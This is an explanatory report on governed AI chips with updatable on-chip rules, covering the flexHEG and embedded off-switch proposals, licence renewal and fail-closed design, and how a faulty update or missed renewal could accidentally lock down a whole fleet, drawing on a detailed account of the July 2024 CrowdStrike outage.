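# Faulty updates and the accidental shutdown of governed AI chips

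## Governed AI chips and how an update could stop them

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres or the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. A governed accelerator also has a built-in mechanism that can restrict its use under rules set by an outside authority, such as a manufacturer, a government or a group of governments. In some proposals, the authority can change the rules after the chips have gone into service. Nobody has yet deployed a fleet of such chips. If somebody does, a mistake in one rule or a single missed renewal could accidentally slow or stop millions of them at once.

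The rules would reach the chips as firmware or alongside it. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Manufacturers update it to fix faults, but a malicious update would give an attacker control of the whole device, so many chips install only signed updates. Signing uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the update. The chip holds the public key and uses it to check the signature against the contents before installing anything. If someone has altered even one bit since the update was signed, the check fails.

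A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved an update's contents, but not that the contents are any good. A rule with a misplaced decimal point, if properly signed, will pass the signature check on every chip that carries the matching public key. Some designs require signatures from several approvers, the parties whose signatures count towards authorising an update. This protects against one rogue signatory, but it doesn't catch a mistake if all the approvers sign the same untested file.

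### Why put rules on the chip at all

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Export controls and licences can keep advanced chips away from particular buyers. The number of operations in a training run is also a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). But the developer supplies the operation count, and Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check it.

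Export controls have a similar weakness, because they govern a chip's sale but by themselves provide no way to find out where it went afterwards. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The problem is worse between rival states. Each may be willing to limit its own AI development if the other does too, but neither wants foreign inspectors reading its code.

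*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would seal the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it, and has access to all data passing in and out. It can sign a statement that, for instance, a training run stayed below some number of operations, without revealing anything else about the run. It can also enforce a ruleset, an updatable set of rules about what work the chip may do. Depending on the version of the scheme, the power to change the ruleset could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A chip that misses a compulsory firmware update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate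 circuit wipes the secret keys and can optionally blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

The rules on governed chips need to be updatable, despite the risk, because fixed rules go out of date. Ansari estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about twenty months and about a thousandfold in five years. A limit built permanently into the chip would soon restrict ordinary work, unless it started so high that it restricted nothing. Petrie and colleagues also argue for flexibility, on the more general ground that nobody knows yet which risks will turn out to be real. The argument is a good one, but an authority that can correct the rule on every chip within days could also break them all that quickly with a faulty update.

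A laptop owner who receives a bad update can usually turn off the faulty program, but a governed AI chip has to prevent its owner from turning off the software that enforces the rules. The owner may be the party those rules are meant to bind.

### Three routes to an accidental shutdown

*The chip accepts a faulty ruleset.* The update is validly signed, but its contents are wrong. Suppose an authority means to block training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but someone types 10<sup>16</sup> by mistake. An accelerator that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second reaches that limit in ten seconds, and if the rule does not distinguish training from other work, everything on the chip stops. A ruleset can also be sensible as policy and still crash the guarantee processor that interprets it. All the accelerator's traffic runs through that processor, so a crash would have much the same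 effect as a ban. Ansari notes that putting enforcement in one enclosed processor makes it easier to protect physically but also creates a single point of failure. The best-known accident of this type is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a defective update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world.

*A required renewal does not arrive.* Under some proposals, a chip stops or restricts work unless it has an operating licence, which is a signed, time-limited permission. The compulsory firmware update in the flexHEG design has the same effect. A renewal might fail because the signing service is down, because the data centre has lost its connection, or because a quorum of states cannot agree on the next version before the old one expires. More careful testing of the ruleset would not prevent any of these failures, because a chip can run out of time even if its rules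 have no faults.

*A tamper sensor fires falsely.* Any sensor sensitive enough to catch a skilled attacker will presumably sometimes mistake rough handling, a power fault or an ageing component for an attack. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely. If that separation holds, a bad ruleset cannot set it off, and false alarms should mostly disable chips one at a time, except when they share a physical cause, such as a defective batch of sensors or a cooling failure that heats a whole building. Rulesets and renewals are more prone to correlated failure, in which many devices fail together from one shared cause, because every chip gets the same ruleset file or waits on the same renewal service.

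The consequences depend on the state the chip ends up in. A throttled chip still works, but more slowly or on a narrower range of jobs. A chip in recoverable lockdown does no work until it receives a valid update or licence, and then carries on as before. A bricked chip cannot work and no ordinary update can restore it, so the owner needs a special repair procedure or a new chip. An expired licence should cause a recoverable lockdown, while blown fuses brick the chip by design. A faulty ruleset could cause any of these states. The main concern is that it could also damage the update mechanism, because the chip then couldn't install even a properly signed correction.

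Designers also have to choose what happens when a check cannot finish. A mechanism fails closed if it then blocks everything, and fails open if it then allows everything. Failing open is plainly better for keeping data centres running, but it is close to useless on its own for governance, because an owner who wanted to escape the rules could unplug the network cable and wait. The flexHEG rule about overdue updates fails closed for this reason. Compromises exist, such as a restrictive fallback that leaves the chip some permitted uses after its ruleset expires, but an accident can still stop the uses that the fallback forbids.

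The standard precaution against a bad update is a staged rollout, in which the publisher sends the update to successively larger groups of devices, starting with a small "canary group", and pauses after each to look for faults. Staging limits the damage from a faulty ruleset if the fault appears during a pause. It offers little protection against a licence server that goes down.

### Where things stand in December 2026

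No fleet of chips with updatable enforcement is in service. Ansari's April 2026 survey grades twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Some kinds of monitoring already work, such as checking cloud providers' billing records or coarsely measuring a site's power draw. On-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations in a way its owner could not falsify, is at the third level, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but engineers put them there for debugging, and firmware can access them. According to an earlier estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years for development, and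 the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill aimed at chip smuggling, would impose a more modest requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable". A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, counts about four options, with the choice left to Commerce. One is ping-based location checking, which typically infers a chip's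 rough position from how long it takes to respond to a signal.

The law requires verification of where chips have gone, so an auditor visiting with an inventory list could satisfy it without any new electronics. It does not require anyone to build a way to disable chips remotely, and a chip that failed a location check under this provision would keep running while officials investigated.

The Chip Security Act has been moving through Congress as part of a larger bill. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to place three export-control measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) records that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,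 backed the chip measures on 3 December, and Faisal describes his approval as the last that the package needed. The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), published the next day, describes limits on sales but does not mention location verification. Under those limits, shipments of certain chips to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume that goes to end users in the United States, and Commerce would have to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. As of 9 December the defence bill had not become law, and the Chip Security Act may differ from the committee's March wording if it becomes law.

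Nvidia has taken steps towards tracking its chips without waiting for Congress. Its Fleet Intelligence software began as an optional service for monitoring the health of GPUs across data centres. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it described a read-only tool that customers install themselves and that cannot alter how a GPU works, and said its GPUs contain no kill switches. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, the companies that rent out GPU capacity, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, contrasts the announcement with Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

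A fault in this kind of read-only software could produce a wrong report and cause a customer a good deal of trouble, but the software has no command to stop the chip. Still, going from tracking to enforcement is a smaller step than it may seem. Petrie and colleagues name export controls and demand for better protection of AI models as two forces likely to bring about flexHEGs, and one of the rules they describe would stop a chip that cannot verify that it is near a trusted landmark. Such a rule needs reliable location checks first, and once it is in place, a broken landmark server could shut down a data centre.

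### An example fleet

To make percentages easier to picture, the worked examples use a hypothetical fleet of 5 million governed accelerators. Its figures are round and don't describe any real company or country. The fleet has 625,000 servers with eight accelerators each, spread across 500 data centres of 10,000 accelerators. Each accelerator draws 1.5 kW including its share of the cooling, so each data centre uses 15 MW and the whole fleet uses 7.5 GW, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. At its reported size, Fleet Intelligence would cover about 2 per cent of this fleet.

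If the signing service fails and chips can't renew their licences, the pace of the shutdown depends on when those licences expire. Suppose that 5 million accelerators have 90-day licences and that each renews on its last valid day. If the expiry dates are spread evenly, about 55,600 accelerators lock each day after the service goes down, equivalent to between five and six whole sites. If the authority instead issued all the licences on the same date, nothing happens for up to 90 days, and then all 5 million stop together.

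No fleet of governed AI chips exists, so nobody can measure how often a faulty update would accidentally shut one down. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from published chip designs, reports on failures in other systems that depend on central updates or permissions, engineering standards, statistics on software rollouts, simple models, experiments on whether diverse software fails together, and estimates of what lost computing capacity would cost. Design documents describe what engineers intend, and a model's results depend on its assumptions. Real accidents are the most informative evidence, but most of them happened to machines that their owners were free to repair by any means, and a governed chip would deliberately deny its owner some of those means.

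## What the published chip designs say about updates and lockdown

Three flexHEG reports from April 2025 contain the fullest public plans for updating a governed chip. They are an overview, a volume on the engineering and a volume on agreements between states. A separate 2025 paper describes a different design, with an off-switch spread across the whole chip. None of these documents contains failure data, but they describe when a chip would stop by design, and some accidental shutdowns would begin with that behaviour.

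### Signatures, licences and version numbers

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a k-of-n signature check. The guarantee processor holds the public keys of n approvers and accepts an update once it has counted valid signatures from k of them. It first computes a hash of the update file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then checks the signatures against the hash one at a time, skipping any from a party not on the list and any second signature from the same party. The procedure does not run the new rules or try them on a workload.

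An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures the chip requires for later updates. A mistake in either could be very hard to undo. If an update replaced the approvers' public keys with wrong ones, the chip would reject every later correction, however many approvers signed it.

Different changes can need different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for a change to a parameter file, provided the new values stay within a specified range. The range would help catch typing errors. If it began at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for example, chips would reject a limit mistyped as 10<sup>16</sup>. But a wrong value within the range could still get through, and it would need fewer approvals than an update to the whole system.

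Signatures keep out unauthorised updates, but they don't make an owner install the authorised ones. To enforce installation, the chip would need regular new licences, each stating the lowest firmware version allowed to run. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if too much time has passed since the last licence, or if the installed firmware is older than the licence allows. It measures time with a secure onboard clock or by counting processor cycles, although an owner could get around a cycle counter by leaving the chip idle to save up permitted use. Licences and updates can arrive by any channel, so a data centre with no internet connection could still receive them.

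The minimum version number lets an authority retire old firmware everywhere without touching it, so a mistake in that field is dangerous. Suppose the current version is 25 and somebody issues licences with a minimum of 52. Every chip that loads such a licence stops, and there is no version 52 to install. A corrected licence would fix this only if the chip accepts a lower minimum after a higher one, and Petrie and Aarne don't specify whether it would.

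### When a ruleset expires

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic configuration for an agreement between states. A small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers, and all of them would have to sign each update. Each update specifies its own lifetime, after which the chip locks down. Three months is again the example, but the first versions might last only a month so that developers could patch bugs quickly, and lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware became more stable. Renewals would therefore be most frequent, at twelve a year instead of four, when the people running the system had the least practice.

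Requiring every signature protects each state from rules it did not agree to, but it also lets any approver cause a lockdown by not signing. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that failed negotiations over the next update could lock all flexHEG devices. They worry mostly about deliberate pressure, where an approver that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. An approver could also miss the deadline because of a change of government or a lost key.

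The proposed remedy is an extension, which prolongs the current version if some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, sign it. Suppose there are five approvers and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of signing on time. A renewal that needs all five signatures succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 per cent, so nearly one in four fails. An extension that needs only three succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time, failing about once in 860 attempts. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and real approvers would not be independent, since one dispute can make several of them refuse at once. Even so, the extension rule probably affects the risk of a missed renewal more than the length of the lifetime.

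Aarne and Petrie do not settle on what fraction of the approvers must sign. If one signature were enough, a lockdown through disagreement would be very unlikely, but an approver could agree to a stricter ruleset with the others, then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in its own data centres. If a majority is required and there are only three approvers, two of them can force concessions from the third. Possible fixes include chips that prove which version they are running, and signing devices that number everything they sign so that an approver can't authorise two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the numbering scheme to further research. They also note that some people might welcome the veto, because AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major party. People who hold that view would not consider a lockdown after failed talks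 an accident.

An extension protects mainly against disagreement. It doesn't help if the delivery service is down, because it still has to reach the chips, or if the current rules are faulty, because it prolongs them.

The other safeguard is a restrictive fallback, which the reports call a baseline ruleset, for chips whose ruleset has expired. It would always allow computation on a small enough scale. Petrie and colleagues describe two ways to define the baseline. The guarantee processor could confirm that the chip belongs to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, or authorities could sign particular workloads in advance as safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. If authorities signed most of the popular models, most of the chips that serve those models to users could run under the baseline all the time without an operating licence, so a missed renewal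 would mainly stop development work.

The first generation of chips, with the least tested firmware and the shortest lifetimes, would probably have no baseline ruleset to fall back on. Aarne and Petrie call a baseline "technically very challenging" for the first versions, though they think designers could perhaps add it later. Petrie and Aarne say its level is hard to choose, because a permissive baseline leaves little to govern and a strict one is almost the same as having none. A security hole in the baseline might also be permanent, since nobody could force owners to install a fix.

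### Why the off-switch withholds permission

The only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to withhold a renewal it needs to keep running, because the chip's owner can't forge one. Letting chips run until somebody sends them a signed order to stop might seem safer, but Petrie and colleagues explain in a footnote that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order.

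The argument is sound if the owner wants to evade the rules, but it makes failing closed part of the off-switch. The chip can't distinguish a refused renewal from a crashed licence server, so operators could not turn this behaviour off as a precaution. Designers can only choose how long the chip waits before it stops and what it may still do afterwards.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licences as cryptographic keys that unlock a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. The chip then shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another licence. A chip would use up its licence only by working, so busy chips would run out first. In a large training run, though, thousands of chips do nearly the same amount of work, so they would tend to run out together.

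*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a minimal form of offline licensing that manufacturers could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update, potentially within a year. The chips would need three fairly common features: a check on the firmware's signature, rollback protection to stop owners from reinstalling an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. This looks like the quickest route to a real fleet of governed chips, and it would begin with an update that adds a new way for working chips to shut down.

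Chips that only have to produce evidence don't need an off-switch. In a verification-only agreement, the guarantee processor only signs statements, each of which identifies the set of rules it refers to. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient here. An owner who distrusts a new version can wait, and a chip with old rules keeps running, although other states may not accept its statements. A missed renewal could not stop the chip, but a bad update could still crash a guarantee processor that handles the chip's traffic.

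Aarne and Petrie think verification-only agreements would probably also be more stable, because if one side is caught cheating, the other can drop its own limits immediately, so the cheater gains less of a lead. But nothing on the chip prevents a violation, and if the agreement collapsed, both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready for a race.

They also describe a compromise they call a ratchet, in which rules can only become more permissive and owners choose whether to install updates. An owner could then avoid a version that had broken other people's chips. But the authority could not tighten the rules in response to a new danger or force anyone to install a security patch.

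### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of logic, such as a circuit that does some of the chip's addition or a switch that routes data. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its stored allowance. Each authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent as many transistors as an Nvidia H100 contains.

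Ansari counts this redundancy as the design's strength, and it does help against attackers, who would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. But it also makes accidental failure more likely for legitimate users, because one faulty part can spoil the whole computation. If each of N blocks has an independent probability p of failing in a way that stops its logic, the chip fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which is close to Np when Np is small. With 10,000 blocks and a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each, about 1 per cent of chips fail, or roughly 50,000 accelerators in the example fleet, unless designers include spare circuits.

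A shared flaw would be much worse, because blocks of the same design are copies of one circuit. If that circuit wrongly rejects a certain form of valid signature, every block on every chip of that generation will reject it. The whole fleet would stop if the authoriser's licences triggered such a flaw, and this is equally likely whether each chip has one block or 10,000. No firmware update could correct the checking circuit or the public keys, because they are hardwired. The authoriser would have to find a form of licence that the flawed circuit accepted.

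Petrie suggests mixing several block designs, including versions without a random number generator, without public-key cryptography or without any cryptography. An attacker would have to overcome all of them, but a flaw in any one could lock out valid users of a legitimate chip. If four designs each had an independent 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one had it would be about 3.9 per cent.

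The blocks could also share an on-chip microcontroller that collects their random numbers and returns their licences. Petrie points out that it needs less protection than the blocks, since they treat everything outside themselves as untrusted. But if the microcontroller's firmware crashed and did not recover, every block on the chip would use up its allowance and stop.

For network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or by physically carrying storage devices. Long licences would not help after a power cut, because every block restarts with an allowance of zero. In the main design, each block also needs a licence for a new random number, so nobody can prepare one in advance. At 1,000 blocks per accelerator, one data centre in the example fleet would need 10 million licences before it could resume full work. For routine renewal, Petrie's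 calculations assume two licences per block per day, or 10 billion a day across the whole example fleet, which is about 116,000 a second.

One variant could run out of licences because it uses a counter instead of a random number and permanently sets one bit of memory for each licence. Petrie allots 2,000 bits, enough for five years of daily licences. Daily renewal uses about 1,825 of them. If every restart uses one extra licence, the remaining 175 allow a restart about every ten days. Petrie does not describe a way to add more.

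The paper covers accidental design faults in one sentence. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects designers to manage the risk with techniques that already work for other parts of a chip. This is reasonable for manufacturing defects but less convincing for design errors, because firmware can sometimes work around a faulty ordinary circuit, whereas these blocks are meant to make workarounds impossible. Petrie doesn't estimate how often false shutdowns would occur.

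### Missing numbers and procedures

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a flexHEG system. The nineteenth, "infrequent false positives", covers both tamper detection and the checks on workloads. They don't say how infrequent false positives must be, although they give rough figures for tolerable extra cost: 1–2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

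A numerical rate of false lockdowns matters because a rate that sounds low for one chip can mean many lockdowns across a fleet. If each accelerator falsely locked once in a hundred years on average, the example fleet would have 50,000 false lockdowns a year, or about 137 a day. A training run on 100,000 of those accelerators would lose two or three a day.

False positives in workload checks could also be hard to resolve. A check that recognises forbidden work by its general pattern will sometimes flag permitted work, and the owner may not want to reveal the real workload to prove the mistake. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the owner could instead produce a small example of a different permitted workload that triggers the same error. This would help the authority correct the rule, but it would not by itself restart the blocked job.

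*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) identified the larger gaps early. It asked how the update process might fail, giving a faulty update and stolen or deleted keys as examples. It left to further work the question of how to recover from bad firmware without weakening security, and it called for thorough testing of the tamper sensors' false-positive rate. The update rules in the 2025 reports specify much about who signs and when rules expire, but they include neither a staged rollout nor a recovery procedure. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap for a development effort of $10 million to $100 million doesn't address either omission. Its four projects cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, accurate records of computation and automated checks.

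In the basic configuration, a correction would need the same unanimous signatures as the faulty update it replaced. The 2024 report describes an option that would let all chips revert to a permanently approved baseline version, which the authors intended as protection against intrusive rules. An owner stuck with a faulty ruleset might also use it to get some work done while waiting for a correction, as long as the fault had not also broken the part of the processor that performs the switch.

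### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia argued publicly that building kill switches into chips would create a single point of failure. The company has an obvious commercial interest in avoiding such requirements, but its argument is still worth answering. The flexHEG reports came out before Nvidia's statement and Petrie's off-switch paper does not cite it, but both contain partial answers.

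One answer is to divide control. Updates would already need signatures from k of n keyholders, and Petrie proposes a similar quorum for the keys that sign licences, with encrypted backups in several places because losing every copy would disable the chips permanently. Dividing control protects well against theft and abuse, but much less well against mistakes the keyholders share.

Another approach is to divide the hardware. Petrie spreads the off-switch over thousands of blocks, and Petrie and Aarne mention using several guarantee processors that vote. These measures remove the single component an attacker could target, but the chips would still depend on a common licence service and, in many cases, a common ruleset. Petrie's suggestion of separate signing keys for different batches of chips goes further. It is meant to limit the damage from a stolen key, but it would also limit the damage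 from a lost one. With ten equal batches, losing every copy of one key would stop 500,000 accelerators in the example fleet instead of 5 million.

Petrie and colleagues conceded in 2024 that an extra processor adds complexity and gives attackers more to target. They proposed to keep it as simple as possible, open its design to public inspection and test its firmware extremely thoroughly, and they expected the compulsory updates to fix any vulnerabilities found later. With inspection and testing, fewer mistakes would reach the chips. The compulsory updates are less reassuring. Nvidia's objection applies to them too, because a faulty update could disable the chips it was supposed to repair.

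## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security product that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost the use of many of their machines for hours or days. CrowdStrike later published a detailed account of its mistake, and Microsoft confirmed the central technical finding from its own crash data. No attacker was involved; CrowdStrike could change the rules on millions of machines and sent them a bad one. The outage is the best-documented precedent for a faulty ruleset on governed chips.

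### How an unused field crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything the computer does. CrowdStrike uses small "channel files" to send the driver new patterns to look for. These files change several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). An interpreter in the sensor reads each file and compares its patterns with activity on the computer.

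CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes. Windows programs use named pipes to pass data to each other. A template is a fixed list of fields, and each rule built on it gives a pattern for every field. The definitions file for this template listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the values supplied values for only 20.

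The mismatch did no harm as long as no rule checked the last field. The early rules all had a wildcard there, a pattern that matches anything, so the interpreter never had to fetch the missing value. The 12 automated test cases had wildcards in that field too. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, but the test rule was designed to match every possible value, so it could not expose a missing one. CrowdStrike released its first rule for the template that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

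One of the two rules CrowdStrike added on 19 July had a real pattern in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked both rules against the definitions file, under which a rule with 21 fields was correct.

On each computer, the interpreter now had to look up a 21st value, but its list held only 20 memory addresses. It read past the end of the list and treated what it found there as another address. The driver checked that this address wasn't zero, the usual sign of a missing value. It wasn't, but it pointed to invalid memory, and trying to read from it crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed this out-of-bounds read from crash reports. An ordinary program that makes such an error can close and restart, but an error in the kernel crashes the whole machine.

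Restarting often didn't help. The sensor had saved the channel file to disk, and its driver loads early in the boot sequence so that malware can't load before it. Many computers therefore got stuck in a boot loop, loading the driver and the file and crashing each time they started.

### Seventy-eight minutes to withdraw, eleven days to recover

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The fault could affect only Windows computers running sensor version 7.11 or later that were online during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. At the same rate, a bad ruleset would reach all 5 million accelerators in the example fleet in 46 minutes.

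Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. A crashed computer could download the replacement only if it kept running long enough after a restart. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug machines into a wired network first, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, somebody usually had to start it in safe mode, which runs Windows with only essential drivers, and delete the file by hand.

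Disk encryption slowed the repair. A computer protected by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk-encryption system, could require a long recovery key before anyone could reach the faulty file. Administrators could repair a cloud server by detaching its virtual disk, attaching it to a working server, deleting the file there and putting the disk back. On 20 July, Microsoft released a tool that ran the repair from a USB drive. SecurityWeek described it as a way to speed up the work, but somebody still had to carry the drive to each machine. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, 45,000 computers crashed, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

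CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. The next day it added the bad file to its list of known threats, so that a sensor with a strong enough network connection might remove the file before it caused another crash. Microsoft has since added a way to remotely repair PCs that won't boot.

By CrowdStrike's count, the number of its Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 per cent of the level before the update by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the release, and to about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages overstate the progress of the repair because they cover all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. If a quarter of the sensors had crashed, for example, 97 per cent online could mean that 12 per cent of the crashed machines were still down. CrowdStrike didn't give the total number of sensors with these figures. It said the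 number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the data can't show the last stage of the recovery.

### Why the file skipped the checks on code

CrowdStrike classed channel files as configuration data and released them under looser rules than code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes both processes. New sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two sensor versions behind. Channel files went through the Content Validator and then to customers without a staged rollout. Running an older sensor did not protect a customer if that version was 7.11 or later.

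CrowdStrike also puts every new sensor version through Microsoft's driver certification, which tests the driver with the channel files that exist at the time. The flawed driver passed before the file that triggered the flaw came out, and nothing required CrowdStrike to certify the driver again with the new file.

Treating the two differently is reasonable because attackers change their methods constantly, and a company that had to recertify a driver for every new pattern would always be late. The file contained no code, as CrowdStrike correctly says, but it specified which position in the list the driver should read, and a wrong position was enough to crash Windows.

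CrowdStrike says it released the July rules because of the stress test in March, its trust in the Content Validator and the success of the four earlier rules. None of these involved running the new file. A computer that loaded the file would crash at its next named-pipe notification, so testing it on a few ordinary PCs would almost certainly have caught the fault.

A ruleset on a governed chip would also be data that a privileged program interprets. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for parameter changes, which rests on the same assumption that data is safer than code. The suggestion is sensible for routine changes, but even a value within the permitted range can make the guarantee processor run code it has never run before. Suppose the ruleset format has a field for the type of workload, and every ruleset for two years sets it to "any". The first ruleset that names a particular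 workload would then make every chip run the code for handling named workloads for the first time, all at once.

CrowdStrike's definitions file incorrectly described what the sensor code supplied, and the Content Validator contained the same error. Similarly, if five governments each wrote their own validator from the same incorrect specification, all five could approve the same faulty ruleset. To catch the fault, at least one of them would need to load the ruleset on a real chip of each supported type, with the firmware then in use, and run a workload.

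### What the outage cost

The most widely quoted loss figure comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The outage disrupted about a quarter of them. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion. The six airlines lost about $860 million, an average of $143 million each, while the average affected manufacturer lost $6 million.

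This estimate comes from a proprietary model, and nobody has checked it by adding up actual losses from company accounts. Parametrix published it on 24 July, while some companies were still repairing computers. It doesn't cover smaller firms or most companies outside the United States. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) says the estimate also leaves out knock-on losses at businesses that depend on the affected companies, so the total cost was probably higher. On the other hand, Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage in the central United States on 18 July, and some companies' losses may be hard to divide between the two.

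Insurers expected to pay only a small part of the losses. Parametrix estimated the insured share at 10 to 20 per cent, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, another firm that models cyber risk, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

The best measurement of physical disruption is from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a system the researchers had built to detect ransomware attacks by checking from outside whether hospitals' internet services responded. It scanned hospital network addresses every three hours, and every two and a half hours it tested the interfaces that let patient-record systems exchange data with other software. In the address scans, a hospital counted as disrupted if the number of responding addresses was at least two standard deviations from its recent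 average.

Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 per cent. The clearest evidence of a sudden common cause is that record-interface outages rose from an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks to 128 on 19 July. The median interruption at organisations whose interfaces failed lasted 5.1 hours. Among the services tracked by address scans, most recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than 48 hours.

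The team identified 1,098 disrupted services and tried to work out what each one did. They judged that 239 had a direct role in patient care, including portals for viewing health records and systems for accessing medical images and monitoring fetuses. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling. More than half were irrelevant to care, such as test systems and donation pages, or could not be identified.

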